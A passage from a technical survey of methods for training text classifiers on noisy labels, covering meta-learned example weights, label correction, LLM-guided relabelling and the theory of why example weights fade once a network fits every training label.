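where the dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. The trusted loss therefore falls fastest for examples whose gradient points the same way as the trusted gradient. The step size cancels when the weights are scaled, which leaves

w_i = max(0, g_v · g_i) / Σ_j max(0, g_v · g_j)

In a layer of a neural network, this agreement combines the similarity of two inputs with the similarity of the corrections their labels produce. A training example that resembles trusted examples gains weight if its label pushes the model in the same direction as theirs, and loses weight if it pushes the model in the opposite direction.

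A model with two parameters illustrates the calculation. It describes each review by two invented features, the balance of praise over complaint (x₁) and the amount of comparison with other films (x₂). The score is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and the probability of "positive" is p = 1/(1 + exp(−score)). The gradient for a review is (p − r) times its features, where r is 1 for a recorded positive and 0 for a recorded negative. At the start θ is (0, 0), so p is 0.5 for every review. The trusted batch holds one plain positive review with features (1, 0) and one plain negative review with features (−1, 0). Both have the gradient (−0.5, 0), so g_v is also (−0.5, 0).

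| Review, recorded as positive | Features | Gradient | Agreement with g_v | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "...under-appreciated little gem..." | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 1 |
| "Lacks depth" (mislabelled) | (−1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | −0.25 | 0 |
| "Ruined every other thriller for me..." (rare) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.3, −0.4) | −0.15 | 0 |

The method removes the mislabelled review, and it removes the thriller review too, because the trusted batch contains no praise phrased as complaint.

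Ren and colleagues tested the method on photographs. On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform errors and 1,000 trusted images, it reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for ordinary training and 78.7% for ordinary training followed by fine-tuning on the trusted images. But random weights, redrawn for every batch, reached 86.1%. The learned weights helped much more when every wrong label was the same "background" class, as happens when annotators overlook things. With only ten trusted images per class, they reached 86.7%, compared with 69.5% for random weights. The fairest comparison in that test was early stopping followed by fine-tuning on the same trusted images, which reached 85.2%.

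The trusted set can be tiny. With 15 trusted images in total, accuracy fell by only about 2%, and using more than about 100 did not improve it further. Fine-tuning directly on the trusted images needed around 1,000 of them to match re-weighting.

### When the trusted loss runs out

The weights depend on the trusted gradient, which shrinks as the model learns the trusted examples. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, analysed what happens then, using a version of the method that keeps a running weight between 0 and 1 for each example. They proved that training passes through three phases:

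- **Alignment.** The weights of correctly labelled examples rise to 1 and those of mislabelled ones fall to 0.
- **Filtering.** The weights stay there while the loss on the trusted set falls.
- **Drift.** The trusted loss is so small that approximation errors outweigh the signal, and mislabelled examples can regain weight.

In an experiment on handwritten digits, the weights drifted only slightly and slowly, but a developer should probably still stop updating them, or stop training, once the trusted loss levels off. The proof assumes a very wide network and two classes. It also assumes that texts of the same class push the network in similar directions and texts of different classes push it in opposite directions. The thriller review does not meet the last condition because its wording is similar to the wording of the negative reviews.

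### A learned curve from loss to weight

*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) replaces the separate weights with a small network that takes an example's loss and returns a weight between 0 and 1. The network has one hidden layer of 100 units, enough to approximate almost any curve, and is trained with the same one-step look-ahead. If the gradients of examples with a loss near 3 tend to align with the gradient on the trusted set, training raises the weight for that loss, and otherwise lowers it.

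The same network learned a different weighting curve from each dataset. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest, the weight rose with the loss, as in focal loss. With 40% uniform label errors, the weight fell as the loss rose, as under the small-loss rule. On a million clothing photographs with natural label errors, the weight rose at first and then fell, so moderately hard examples received the most weight. The developer therefore doesn't have to decide in advance whether a high loss indicates a wrong label or an underrepresented class.

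Accuracy rose from 70.4% to 75.2% on the imbalanced data, and from 68.1% to 89.3% with 40% uniform errors, though the 68.1% baseline had no early stopping. On correctly labelled CIFAR-10, the method lowered accuracy from 95.6% to 94.5%.

The same curve applies to the whole dataset, however, so it gives "Lacks depth" and the thriller review similar weights, as other loss-based schemes do. If a dataset has both many errors and small classes, the curve can only be a compromise. *CMW-Net* (2022) learns different curves for different kinds of class, but this separation helps only groups that have their own label. Both methods need a trusted set with correct labels and equal numbers of examples per class.

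### Correcting the label instead of the weight

Giving "Lacks depth" a weight of 0 stops it from doing harm but discards a useful negative review. Zheng, Awadallah and Dumais (2021), in *Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning*, train a second network to supply a better label. This network takes the classifier's internal representation of the text and the recorded label, and returns a probability for each class. The classifier trains on those probabilities. After every few classifier steps, the program adjusts the correction network so that a classifier trained on its labels would have a lower loss on the trusted set.

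Unlike Meta-Weight-Net, the correction network receives a description of the text, so it can in principle treat two reviews with the same loss differently. But if it has learned from the trusted set only that complaint wording means "negative", it will relabel the thriller review as negative.

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on four large text datasets with 100 trusted texts per class. The table gives test accuracy averaged over uniform and single-flip errors at noise rates from 0% to 100%.

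| Dataset | Classes | Meta-Weight-Net | Transition matrix from the trusted set | Meta label correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 4 | 75.9 | 83.9 | 85.3 |
| Yelp reviews | 5 | 51.3 | 60.1 | 62.6 |
| Amazon reviews | 5 | 49.5 | 60.3 | 61.2 |
| Yahoo answers | 10 | 60.2 | 68.0 | 73.7 |

Re-weighting scored 8 to 11 points below the next-worst method, falling behind mainly as the noise rate rose. When nearly every label is wrong, no set of weights can recover the correct ones, but a correction method can still learn which correct labels the wrong ones stand for.

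The table also lacks the most important comparison, a BERT model trained only on the trusted texts. Zheng and colleagues left it out because earlier papers had found it weaker. But in a 2023 study of rule-made labels that included both learning to re-weight and meta label correction, Zhu and colleagues found that training directly on trusted examples often works better. Learning to re-weight was one of the strongest methods that used the trusted labels only for validation or guidance.

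### What the look-ahead costs

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass through the network per batch. Learning to re-weight adds a pass over the trusted examples, a pass that differentiates through the provisional step, and the final weighted update. Ren and colleagues estimate that this takes about three times the normal training time.

Looking more than one step ahead is harder. The exact calculation inverts a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, or about 10¹⁶ entries for BERT's 110 million parameters. Approximations that avoid the inversion still use a lot of memory, and most assume a simpler training algorithm than the one developers use for language models.

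Choe, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Making Scalable Meta Learning Practical*, replace the matrix with the identity and adjust for the training algorithm actually used. To estimate the remaining term when weighting examples, they move the parameters slightly along the gradient of the trusted loss, then slightly against it, and compare example i's loss at the two points. The example's weight goes up if its loss is lower at the point where the trusted loss is lower.

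Choe and colleagues' method processed up to 1.7 times as many examples per second as other methods of this family on one graphics processor, with half the memory. On several processors, it was 4.8 times as fast and used about a quarter of the memory. They report that learned weights and corrected labels consistently improved text classification with BERT and RoBERTa.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the second gradient pass. They compare the network's internal representation of each training example with those of the trusted examples, and give higher scores to examples that resemble trusted ones with the same label. With 2,000 trusted images, this reached 73.2% on CIFAR-100 with 40% single-flip errors, against 42.7% for ordinary training and 61.7% for the best competing method. Their theory requires adding this score to the example's weight, but the update printed in their paper subtracts it,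 which would push the weights of correctly labelled examples towards zero.

### Groups missing from the trusted set

In the two-parameter example, the thriller review got a weight of 0 because the trusted batch had nothing like it. The table shows what the weights would be if 5% of the trusted examples were of its kind and correctly labelled positive. It gives them at the start of training and after the model has learned the common pattern (θ = (3, 0), so that plain praise gets a probability of 0.95).

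| Trusted examples | Stage | Ordinary review | "Lacks depth" | Thriller review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None like the thriller review | Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| None like the thriller review | Later | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% like it | Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% like it | Later | 0.06 | 0 | 0.94 |

At the start, the plain reviews dominate the trusted gradient, and the rare thriller review still gets no weight. Once the model classifies the plain reviews correctly, their gradients shrink, and the few unusual trusted reviews supply most of the remaining gradient. The thriller review then gets nearly all the weight. No scheme based on loss alone could do this, because "Lacks depth" still has a higher loss than the thriller review.

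The weights depend on the mix of reviews in the trusted set, though. If 10% of the trusted reviews are of the unusual kind, "Lacks depth" gets 14% of the weight in the later stage. This is because training on its wrong label makes the model treat complaints as praise, which briefly lowers the loss on the trusted set.

When a group of examples shares no wording with any trusted example, its agreement with the trusted gradient is close to zero, and may be slightly positive or slightly negative depending on which trusted examples are in the batch. The group's weight is therefore arbitrary. It is sometimes large, because the final scaling inflates small weights when every weight in the batch is small.

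Ren and colleagues showed that the method can protect a small class when the trusted set includes it. They trained a network to tell two handwritten digits apart, with one digit up to 200 times as common as the other. With five trusted images of each digit, the error rate rose by only about 2% at a ratio of 200 to 1. Standard remedies for imbalance, such as resampling, did far worse.

That test needed only a balanced count of labels. Balancing the trusted set by class does not help a subgroup within a class, and random sampling often misses small subgroups. If praise phrased as complaint makes up 0.2% of all reviews, a random trusted set of 400 has a 45% chance of containing none. A developer would need to check about 2,500 reviews to expect five such examples.

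The theory in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), which deals with human judgements about pairs of chatbot replies, assumes that every example has some chance of entering the trusted set and that this chance does not depend on the correct label. An annotator who skips confusing texts violates the first assumption. For projects whose trusted labels are wrong or missing, the paper describes DAC-MR, which checks whether the model gives the same answer for altered versions of an input. This removes the need for trusted labels, but a model can be consistently wrong about a rare group.

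None of the text experiments with learned weights or corrected labels reports accuracy for rare groups. The calculations above show only what the formulas imply, and a fine-tuned language model may behave differently.

### Guidance from an outside language model

A large language model can act as the trusted judge if nobody has time to check labels. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Noise-Robust Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Language Models via External Guidance*, asked ChatGPT for a confidence in every class for each training text. They then divided the texts into three groups:

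- **Easy and correct.** ChatGPT's label matches the recorded one. BERT trains on it normally.
- **Hard but correct.** The labels differ, but neither ChatGPT nor BERT is confident. BERT trains on the recorded label, plus some weight on any class that both models favour.
- **Wrong.** The labels differ and at least one model is confident. BERT trains on ChatGPT's probabilities instead of the recorded label.

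ChatGPT classified only 75.3% of the 20 Newsgroups training texts and 81.4% of the AG-News training texts correctly. But with 20% uniform label errors, the recorded labels it agreed with were correct 99.5% and 99.0% of the time, respectively. This is expected when label errors are random. On 20 Newsgroups, ChatGPT and the recorded label are both right on about 0.753 × 0.8 = 60% of texts, and they share the same wrong label on only 0.247 × 0.2/19 = 0.3%, because a random error can be any of 19 wrong classes.

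With 40% uniform errors, the method raised accuracy from 71.7% to 76.9% on 20 Newsgroups and from 78.3% to 88.6% on AG-News. The AG-News gain looks less impressive beside the 92.4% that BERT reached with early stopping alone in the 2022 comparison, though the set-ups may differ. On the rule-labelled Hausa headlines, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 51.7%.

An outside model can recognise that a rare example is correctly labelled, which is its main advantage over a small trusted set. A model trained on many film reviews may classify the thriller review as positive, which matches its label and puts it in the first group. The model is more likely to misjudge texts labelled by a project's own conventions. The prompt that Wang and colleagues used lists the class names but not the annotation guidelines, so the model may give high confidence to a different label from the one that is right under those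 guidelines. Among the texts that the method treated as wrongly labelled, ChatGPT's answer was correct for 69% on 20 Newsgroups and 76% on AG-News.

Worked examples in the prompt can convey some of those conventions. NoiseAL, the method in *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025), finds the training texts most similar to one with a doubtful label and shows them to the language model with their labels before asking for a new label. If the similar texts have the same systematic error in their labels, the language model will learn it from the prompt.

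### The dual low-rank detector

*Weed Out, Then Harvest* (Yuan, Chen and Zhang, 2025) introduces Delora, which first trains a detector to choose the examples and then a new classifier to learn from them. Using separate models is meant to keep loss-based selection from reinforcing its own mistakes.

Delora's detector is a frozen language model with two low-rank corrections, one meant to learn correct labels and the other wrong ones. To separate them, training penalises how much each correction changes from one epoch to the next. The penalty on the "clean" correction grows over time, so that correction learns early and then almost stops. The penalty on the "noisy" one shrinks, so it learns late, when networks usually memorise errors. Delora accepts a label if its loss is lower under the clean correction than under the noisy one, so it needs no fixed cut-off.

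The detector also needs examples of correct and wrong labels. Yuan and colleagues get the correct ones from texts where GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, agrees with the recorded label. They make the wrong ones by pairing each text with a randomly chosen other class. In the published formula, the probability that a label is correct rises with the loss under the clean correction, when it should fall. Swapping the two losses fixes the error.

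In the second stage, GPT-4o relabels the rejected texts, using accepted ones as worked examples. The new classifier trains on the accepted texts with cross-entropy and on the relabelled ones with reverse cross-entropy, which is less sensitive to wrong labels. The table gives test accuracy for Llama 3.1, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, trained on labels with 40% uniform errors. The fifth column gives GPT-4o's own accuracy on the test texts.

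| Dataset | Ordinary training | NoiseAL | Delora | GPT-4o alone | Training on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC questions | 90.2 | 96.5 | 97.6 | 71.4 | 98.6 |
| SST-2 | 64.6 | 86.3 | 95.8 | 91.5 | 97.0 |
| SST-5 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 55.6 | 70.5 | 58.1 |
| AG-News | 88.4 | 90.3 | 95.3 | 84.5 | 96.2 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 72.8 | 77.1 | 82.2 | 72.2 | 88.1 |

Delora comes within 1 to 6 points of training on correct labels. But on SST-5, GPT-4o alone beats every trained classifier, including the one trained on correct labels, so training on that dataset makes sense only if a developer wants a cheaper or private model. As outside models improve, they will beat trained classifiers on more tasks.

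The detector's results look better than they should because the small-loss rule was a weak baseline. On TREC with 40% uniform errors, 99.3% of the labels Delora accepted were correct, against 60.2% for the small-loss rule. Since 60% of the labels were correct to begin with, the small-loss rule did no better than picking texts at random. It also did no better than chance on SST-2 and SST-5, although BERT's losses had separated planted errors very well in the 2021 experiments by Tänzer and colleagues. Llama may have memorised the errors before anyone measured its losses.

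Delora's accuracy depends partly on GPT-4o. On TREC with 40% uniform errors, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.0% when the detector was not trained on GPT-4o's agreements, and to 94.3% when the relabelled texts were removed. Two low-rank corrections without penalties reached 77.8%, compared with 90.2% for a single ordinary one.

The second correction raised memory use from 10.4 to 13.6 gigabytes, less than NoiseAL's 21.7. These figures exclude the calls to GPT-4o. The method makes at least one call for every training text, and one of the test datasets, a product catalogue, has 400,000 training texts. Yuan and colleagues also chose their training settings on a clean development set, so the method still needs checked labels.

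### When the outside model shares the annotators' errors

Both methods treat agreement between the outside model and the recorded label as evidence that the label is right. This works if the model's mistakes differ from those in the labels. Suppose 20% of the labels in a two-class task are wrong and the outside model is 80% accurate.

| Texts on which both give the same wrong label | Texts on which they agree | Share of those that are wrong |
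|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent mistakes) | 68% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 80% | 12.5% |
| 20% (identical mistakes) | 100% | 20% |

In the last row the filter accepts everything, so it removes no errors. This is likely when a project uses the same language model, or a closely related one, to label the data and then to check it. If the model labels harmless comments as toxic because they contain "you", it will approve those labels when it checks them. In Delora, the shared errors would enter the detector's training as examples of correct labels, and GPT-4o would repeat them when relabelling.

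The published tests provide little evidence about this risk. Most used errors inserted at random. In the harder tests, the errors depended on the text, but for Delora they came from the mistakes of a small network that reads word by word, and there is no particular reason to expect GPT-4o to make the same ones. The keyword-labelled headlines are a better test of systematic errors. On these, Delora raised accuracy from 49.8% to 60.1% for Hausa and from 67.0% to 78.6% for Yorùbá, far larger gains than the earlier remedies achieved. But a keyword rule and a language model also make different mistakes, and the results for these headlines do not include GPT-4o's own accuracy, so much of the gain may come from passing GPT-4o's labels on to a smaller model.

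A developer can use the trusted set to estimate what share of label errors the filter will let through, by counting how often the outside model repeats the wrong label on checked texts whose original labels were wrong. With 50 such texts, the estimate is accurate to about 14 percentage points, which is enough to tell independent mistakes from copied ones.

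## Whether weights still matter once the model fits every example

Every re-weighting scheme relies on an example's weight changing what the finished model has learned. This holds for a small model. A straight line can't pass through every point in a scattered cloud, for example, so the weights determine which points it fits badly. But a large neural network may be able to predict every recorded label in the training set. It can then push all the losses towards zero together, whatever their weights, so the weights may change how training proceeds without changing the final model.

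### A weight of 0.1 in a two-parameter model

The two-parameter model from the last section, with its score θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, can show how this happens. Suppose x₁ now stands for the wording of "Lacks depth" and x₂ for the wording of ordinary complaints. The training set has two reviews:

- "Lacks depth", with features (1, 0), wrongly recorded as positive. The developer suspects the label and gives it a weight w.
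- An ordinary complaint, with features (0, 1), correctly recorded as negative, with a weight of 1.

Write m for a review's margin, the score in favour of its recorded label. The reviews share no features, so each one trains its own parameter. With very small steps, gradient descent on cross-entropy raises the margin at the rate w/(1 + exp(m)). Starting from zero, the margin at training time t (the number of steps times the step size) satisfies

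m + exp(m) = 1 + wt

The weight only multiplies the training time t, so a weight of 0.1 makes the model learn the wrong label ten times more slowly and has no other effect.

A new complaint with features (1, 0.8) shares wording with both reviews. The table gives its score for three choices of w. A negative score is correct.

| Training time t | w = 1 | w = 0.1 | w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.44 | −1.30 | −1.74 |
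| 1,000 | +1.38 | −0.95 | −5.52 |
| 100,000 | +2.30 | 0.00 | −9.21 |
| 1,000,000 | +2.76 | +0.46 | −11.05 |

With a weight of 0.1, the model classifies the new complaint correctly until about t = 100,000 and wrongly from then on. Both margins keep growing, roughly as the logarithm of t, but the difference between them settles at log 10, or about 2.3, so it matters less and less. With a weight of 0, the model never learns the wrong label, so the prediction stays correct.

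### The maximum-margin boundary

In the limit, the ratio of θ₁ to −θ₂ is 1, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training review. The position of this maximum-margin boundary depends on where the training reviews lie, not on their weights.

Training data are separable if some flat boundary agrees with every label. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on cross-entropy then moves any linear classifier towards the max-margin boundary, which is the separating boundary farthest from its nearest examples. The parameters grow without limit, and each example's loss shrinks exponentially as its margin grows, so the examples nearest the boundary come to supply almost all of the remaining loss. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* why weights don't change this boundary. A weight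 of 3 is equivalent to adding two extra copies of the example, and extra copies don't change how far a boundary is from its nearest examples.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved the result for weights between 1/M and M, where M is any fixed number above 1. They also bounded the distance between the model's direction and the maximum-margin direction after t steps. The bound is proportional to

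[log n + D + M] / (γ log t)

where n is the number of examples and γ is the largest possible margin. D measures how far the weights are from the shares in which the training points determine the boundary. The weights affect only the numerator, so they change the speed of convergence and not its destination. Convergence is very slow in any case, because halving the bound means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

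D is smallest when the weight is on the points nearest the boundary, and Xu and colleagues suggest giving such points more weight to speed up training. But in data with wrong labels, many of those points are mislabelled, and a network that converged faster would also memorise the wrong labels faster.

Most schemes recompute their weights during training. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to changing weights, provided that no weight tends to zero. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) Its theorems cover linear models and, with squared loss, very wide networks. A loss-based weight can violate this condition, since it falls towards zero if the model gives a label ever lower probability. If the model memorises the label instead, the loss falls and the weight rises back to normal,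 so the scheme no longer reduces that label's influence.

### Class weights from 256:1 to 1:256

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the linear result holds for practical networks. They trained an image network on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs from CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs, using 17 weightings of the two classes, from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the share of test images that the network classified as dogs depended strongly on the weights. By the end, that share had no clear relation to the weights, and accuracy was between 80% and 85% throughout.

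The networks also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that shared a weighting and differed only in their random seed. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine seeds for each weighting before comparing the weightings, which removes some chance variation.

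Byrd and Lipton then fine-tuned BERT to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Models trained with different example weights again ended up making similar predictions, but with the more extreme weights, the share of pairs classified as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, when the weights still have a strong effect. The 100-epoch figure may not apply to Adam, the usual training algorithm for BERT, because Byrd and Lipton used plain gradient descent on small batches.

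In one image experiment with 5% of the labels in each class flipped, the class weights still had little effect once the network had fitted the training set. But a class weight applies to flipped and correct labels alike, so the experiment did not test down-weighting suspected errors.

Some changes to the training did preserve an effect:

- **L2 regularisation**, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, restored part of it. The penalty stops the parameters from growing without limit, which the maximum-margin result requires. Byrd and Lipton found this awkward, because the strength of the weights then depends on a setting that has nothing to do with them.
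- **Dropout**, which switches off random units during training, does not limit the parameters and restored nothing.
- **Batch normalisation**, which rescales the values inside a network, kept some effect alive for 1,000 epochs in one type of network. Removing it made the effect vanish. Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain this.
- **Sub-sampling**, or deleting part of one class, had a lasting effect. The network assigned more test images to the larger class, and weighting the smaller class more heavily did not undo this.

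### What weights do before training ends

If weights change only the path that training takes, they are useful to a developer who stops training early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, worked out how the path changes when some classes are small. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, the common from the rare by step 150, and the rare digits from each other at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it learned all three distinctions about equally well by step 70.

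To explain this, they analysed a simplified model with squared loss, in which the time taken to learn each distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the table of labels. If the common classes are R times as large as the rare ones, the unweighted model takes √R times as long to learn the last distinction as the first, or 3.2 times as long for R = 10. With weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size, the factor is 1.13 for R = 10 and never exceeds 1.41. The weighted and unweighted models eventually reach the same solution.

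Their analysis covers class weights on correct labels, but the two-parameter example suggests that a low weight on a suspect label works in the same way. The low weight lengthens the time between the model learning the common pattern and memorising the error, and the developer still has to stop training within that time. A comparison of weighted and unweighted models will therefore tend to find no benefit if it trains both to convergence, but may find a large one if it stops both after three epochs.

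Long training can also erase the benefit of weighting. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned BERT to detect toxic comments in CivilComments, where the larger class is nearly eight times the size of the smaller one. They measured accuracy on the group the model classified least accurately, where a group combines a class with whether the comment mentions an identity such as a religion. Both giving the smaller class more weight and sampling it more often made this accuracy collapse during training, until it was no better than with no correction. They think the model overfitted the few examples that carried so much weight. Well-tuned early stopping appeared to prevent the collapse.

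### Penalties and models that can't fit everything

An L2 penalty also preserves the effect of weights, but only if it is strong enough. In the two-parameter example with w = 0.1, adding a penalty of (μ/2)(θ₁² + θ₂²) with μ = 0.01 keeps the new complaint's score at −1.05 however long training runs, which is correct. With μ = 0.000001, the score ends at +0.18, which is wrong. Zhai and colleagues proved a general version of this result for very wide networks. If the penalised model still fits the training data almost perfectly, it makes nearly the same predictions as an unweighted, unpenalised model. A penalty that makes weights matter must therefore noticeably worsen the fit to the training labels, which may be desirable when some of those labels are wrong.

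When a model is too small to fit every label, fitting some examples better means fitting others worse, so the example weights still have an effect. Xu and colleagues proved this for linear models on data that no flat boundary can separate. Low-rank fine-tuning may sometimes be such a case, as in Steele's experiments with the lowest ranks.

Retraining only the last layer of a network is another. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied it for two classes, using squared loss and points scattered normally around each class centre. The usual weight for the smaller class is the ratio of class sizes, r. They found that equal error rates require a larger one:

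r + (r − 1) × δ / (2π − δ)

Here π is the smaller class's share of the data, and δ is the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of examples. BERT's last layer has 768 inputs. With 7,680 examples, a tenth of them in the smaller class, r is 9 but the required weight is 17. With 3,840 examples or fewer, no weight can equalise the two classes' error rates. In this setting, weighting also did better than deleting the larger class's surplus examples, because deletion leaves too little data. In the paper's experiments on photographs, smaller samples also needed larger weights.

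### Losses with a heavier tail

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the exponential tail of cross-entropy. Because the loss is roughly exp(−m) at large margins, multiplying it by w is the same as shifting the margin by log w, which becomes negligible. They propose a loss that falls more slowly, such as 1/m once the margin is large. With that loss, gradient descent on separable data tends towards the direction that minimises

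Σ_i w_i / m_i

over all parameter settings of length 1 that classify every training example as recorded. The weights stay in the formula, so they affect the final boundary.

In the two-parameter example, solving this makes the ratio of the two margins equal to the cube root of w, which is 0.46 for w = 0.1. The new complaint's score is then proportional to 0.46 − 0.8, which is negative however long training lasts. The model still predicts "positive" for "Lacks depth" itself, so it has memorised the wrong label, but the error does less damage to its predictions for similar texts. The cube root also explains why Wang and colleagues had to use a weight of about τ³, instead of τ, to correct an imbalance of τ to 1.

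The tests compared the heavier-tailed loss with cross-entropy on two sets of photographs, training the networks past the point where they fitted every label. Weights made little difference with cross-entropy, and the heavier-tailed loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9 points. Early stopping improved both losses. Deleting examples from the larger groups and training with ordinary cross-entropy was also competitive. None of these tests used text or wrong labels.

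### A small weight and a weight of zero

The theorems of Xu and colleagues and of Zhai and colleagues both require weights above zero. A weight of zero removes the example from training, which can change the maximum-margin boundary.

*Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026), a paper on choosing treatments for individual patients, contains a similar result for two-layer networks. Positive weights do not change the limiting maximum-margin problem, but if that problem has several solutions, the weights may affect which one training reaches.

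Deleting a suspect example and giving it a weight of 0.01 can lead to different models after long training, even though the models look almost the same after one epoch. Experiments on class balance support this. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that deleting examples of the majority group gave large image models a low error on minority groups, while giving the minority more weight did not. The hard masks that Merdjanovska and colleagues applied to suspect tokens also count as removal for as long as they stay in place.

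A model can still learn from an example given a small weight, but not from one that has been deleted. LaBonte and colleagues saw the effect of deletion in photographs of birds, where the larger class contained a small group of land birds pictured over water. Cutting the larger class to the size of the smaller one also shrank this group, and accuracy fell on the group the model classified least accurately. Deleting only part of the larger class and sampling the smaller class more often to make up the difference worked better than either method alone, both on the bird photographs and on CivilComments.

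Filters for wrong labels can also delete too much. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) compared two of them, confident learning and dataset cartography, on text classification. On an emotion dataset of 49,123 examples, they flagged 3.75% and 9.28% of the labels respectively, and removing these did not improve the F1 score of about 0.94. On a dataset of only 2,337 examples, confident learning flagged 35%, an abnormally high share according to the paper. A classifier trained on so little data makes many mistakes, which the filter flags as label errors.

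### Tests on language models

Recent results on language models are mixed, as one would expect if the effect of weights depends on how long and how successfully a model trains. *eTracer* (2026), a paper on matching claims to evidence, compares three fine-tuned models with and without a tenfold weight on one of three classes. The weight raised F1 by 1.9 points for DeBERTa and 0.3 for BART, but lowered it by 0.8 for the third model.

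Bui and Wang (2026), in *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications*, found a much larger effect. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on six text tasks, and with some random seeds the model gave every text the same label. In a failed run, the gradients from correctly and wrongly classified examples pointed in opposing directions in 90% of the steps and largely cancelled out. Scaling down the gradients of correctly classified examples raised average accuracy from 78.7% to 85.8% and cut the standard deviation between runs from 11.1 points to 1.4.

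This doesn't contradict the maximum-margin result, which assumes that training succeeds in fitting every example. When training can get stuck, re-weighting can change the final model as well as the path to it. But the method keeps full weight on the examples that the model gets wrong, so on data with many wrong labels it would probably speed up memorisation.

For larger models, the evidence favours weights, though it comes mostly from tasks other than classification:

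- *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that re-weighting consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning on LLaMA and Qwen models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.
- *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model for writing programs, scored lower without the weights at every amount of training data tested.
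- *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) combines both approaches by selecting examples first and then weighting the ones it keeps. Several selection methods, including this one, did better with 5% of the data than training on all of it.

These comparisons show that weights or selection helped at the point where training stopped, but not whether the advantage of weights would last through longer training. A developer can check this by training one model with weights and one without, then comparing their predictions on the same carefully labelled texts at the planned stopping point and again several epochs later. If the two models' predictions have become more similar by the second check, the benefit of the weights depends on stopping early, and changing the number of epochs means choosing the weights again.
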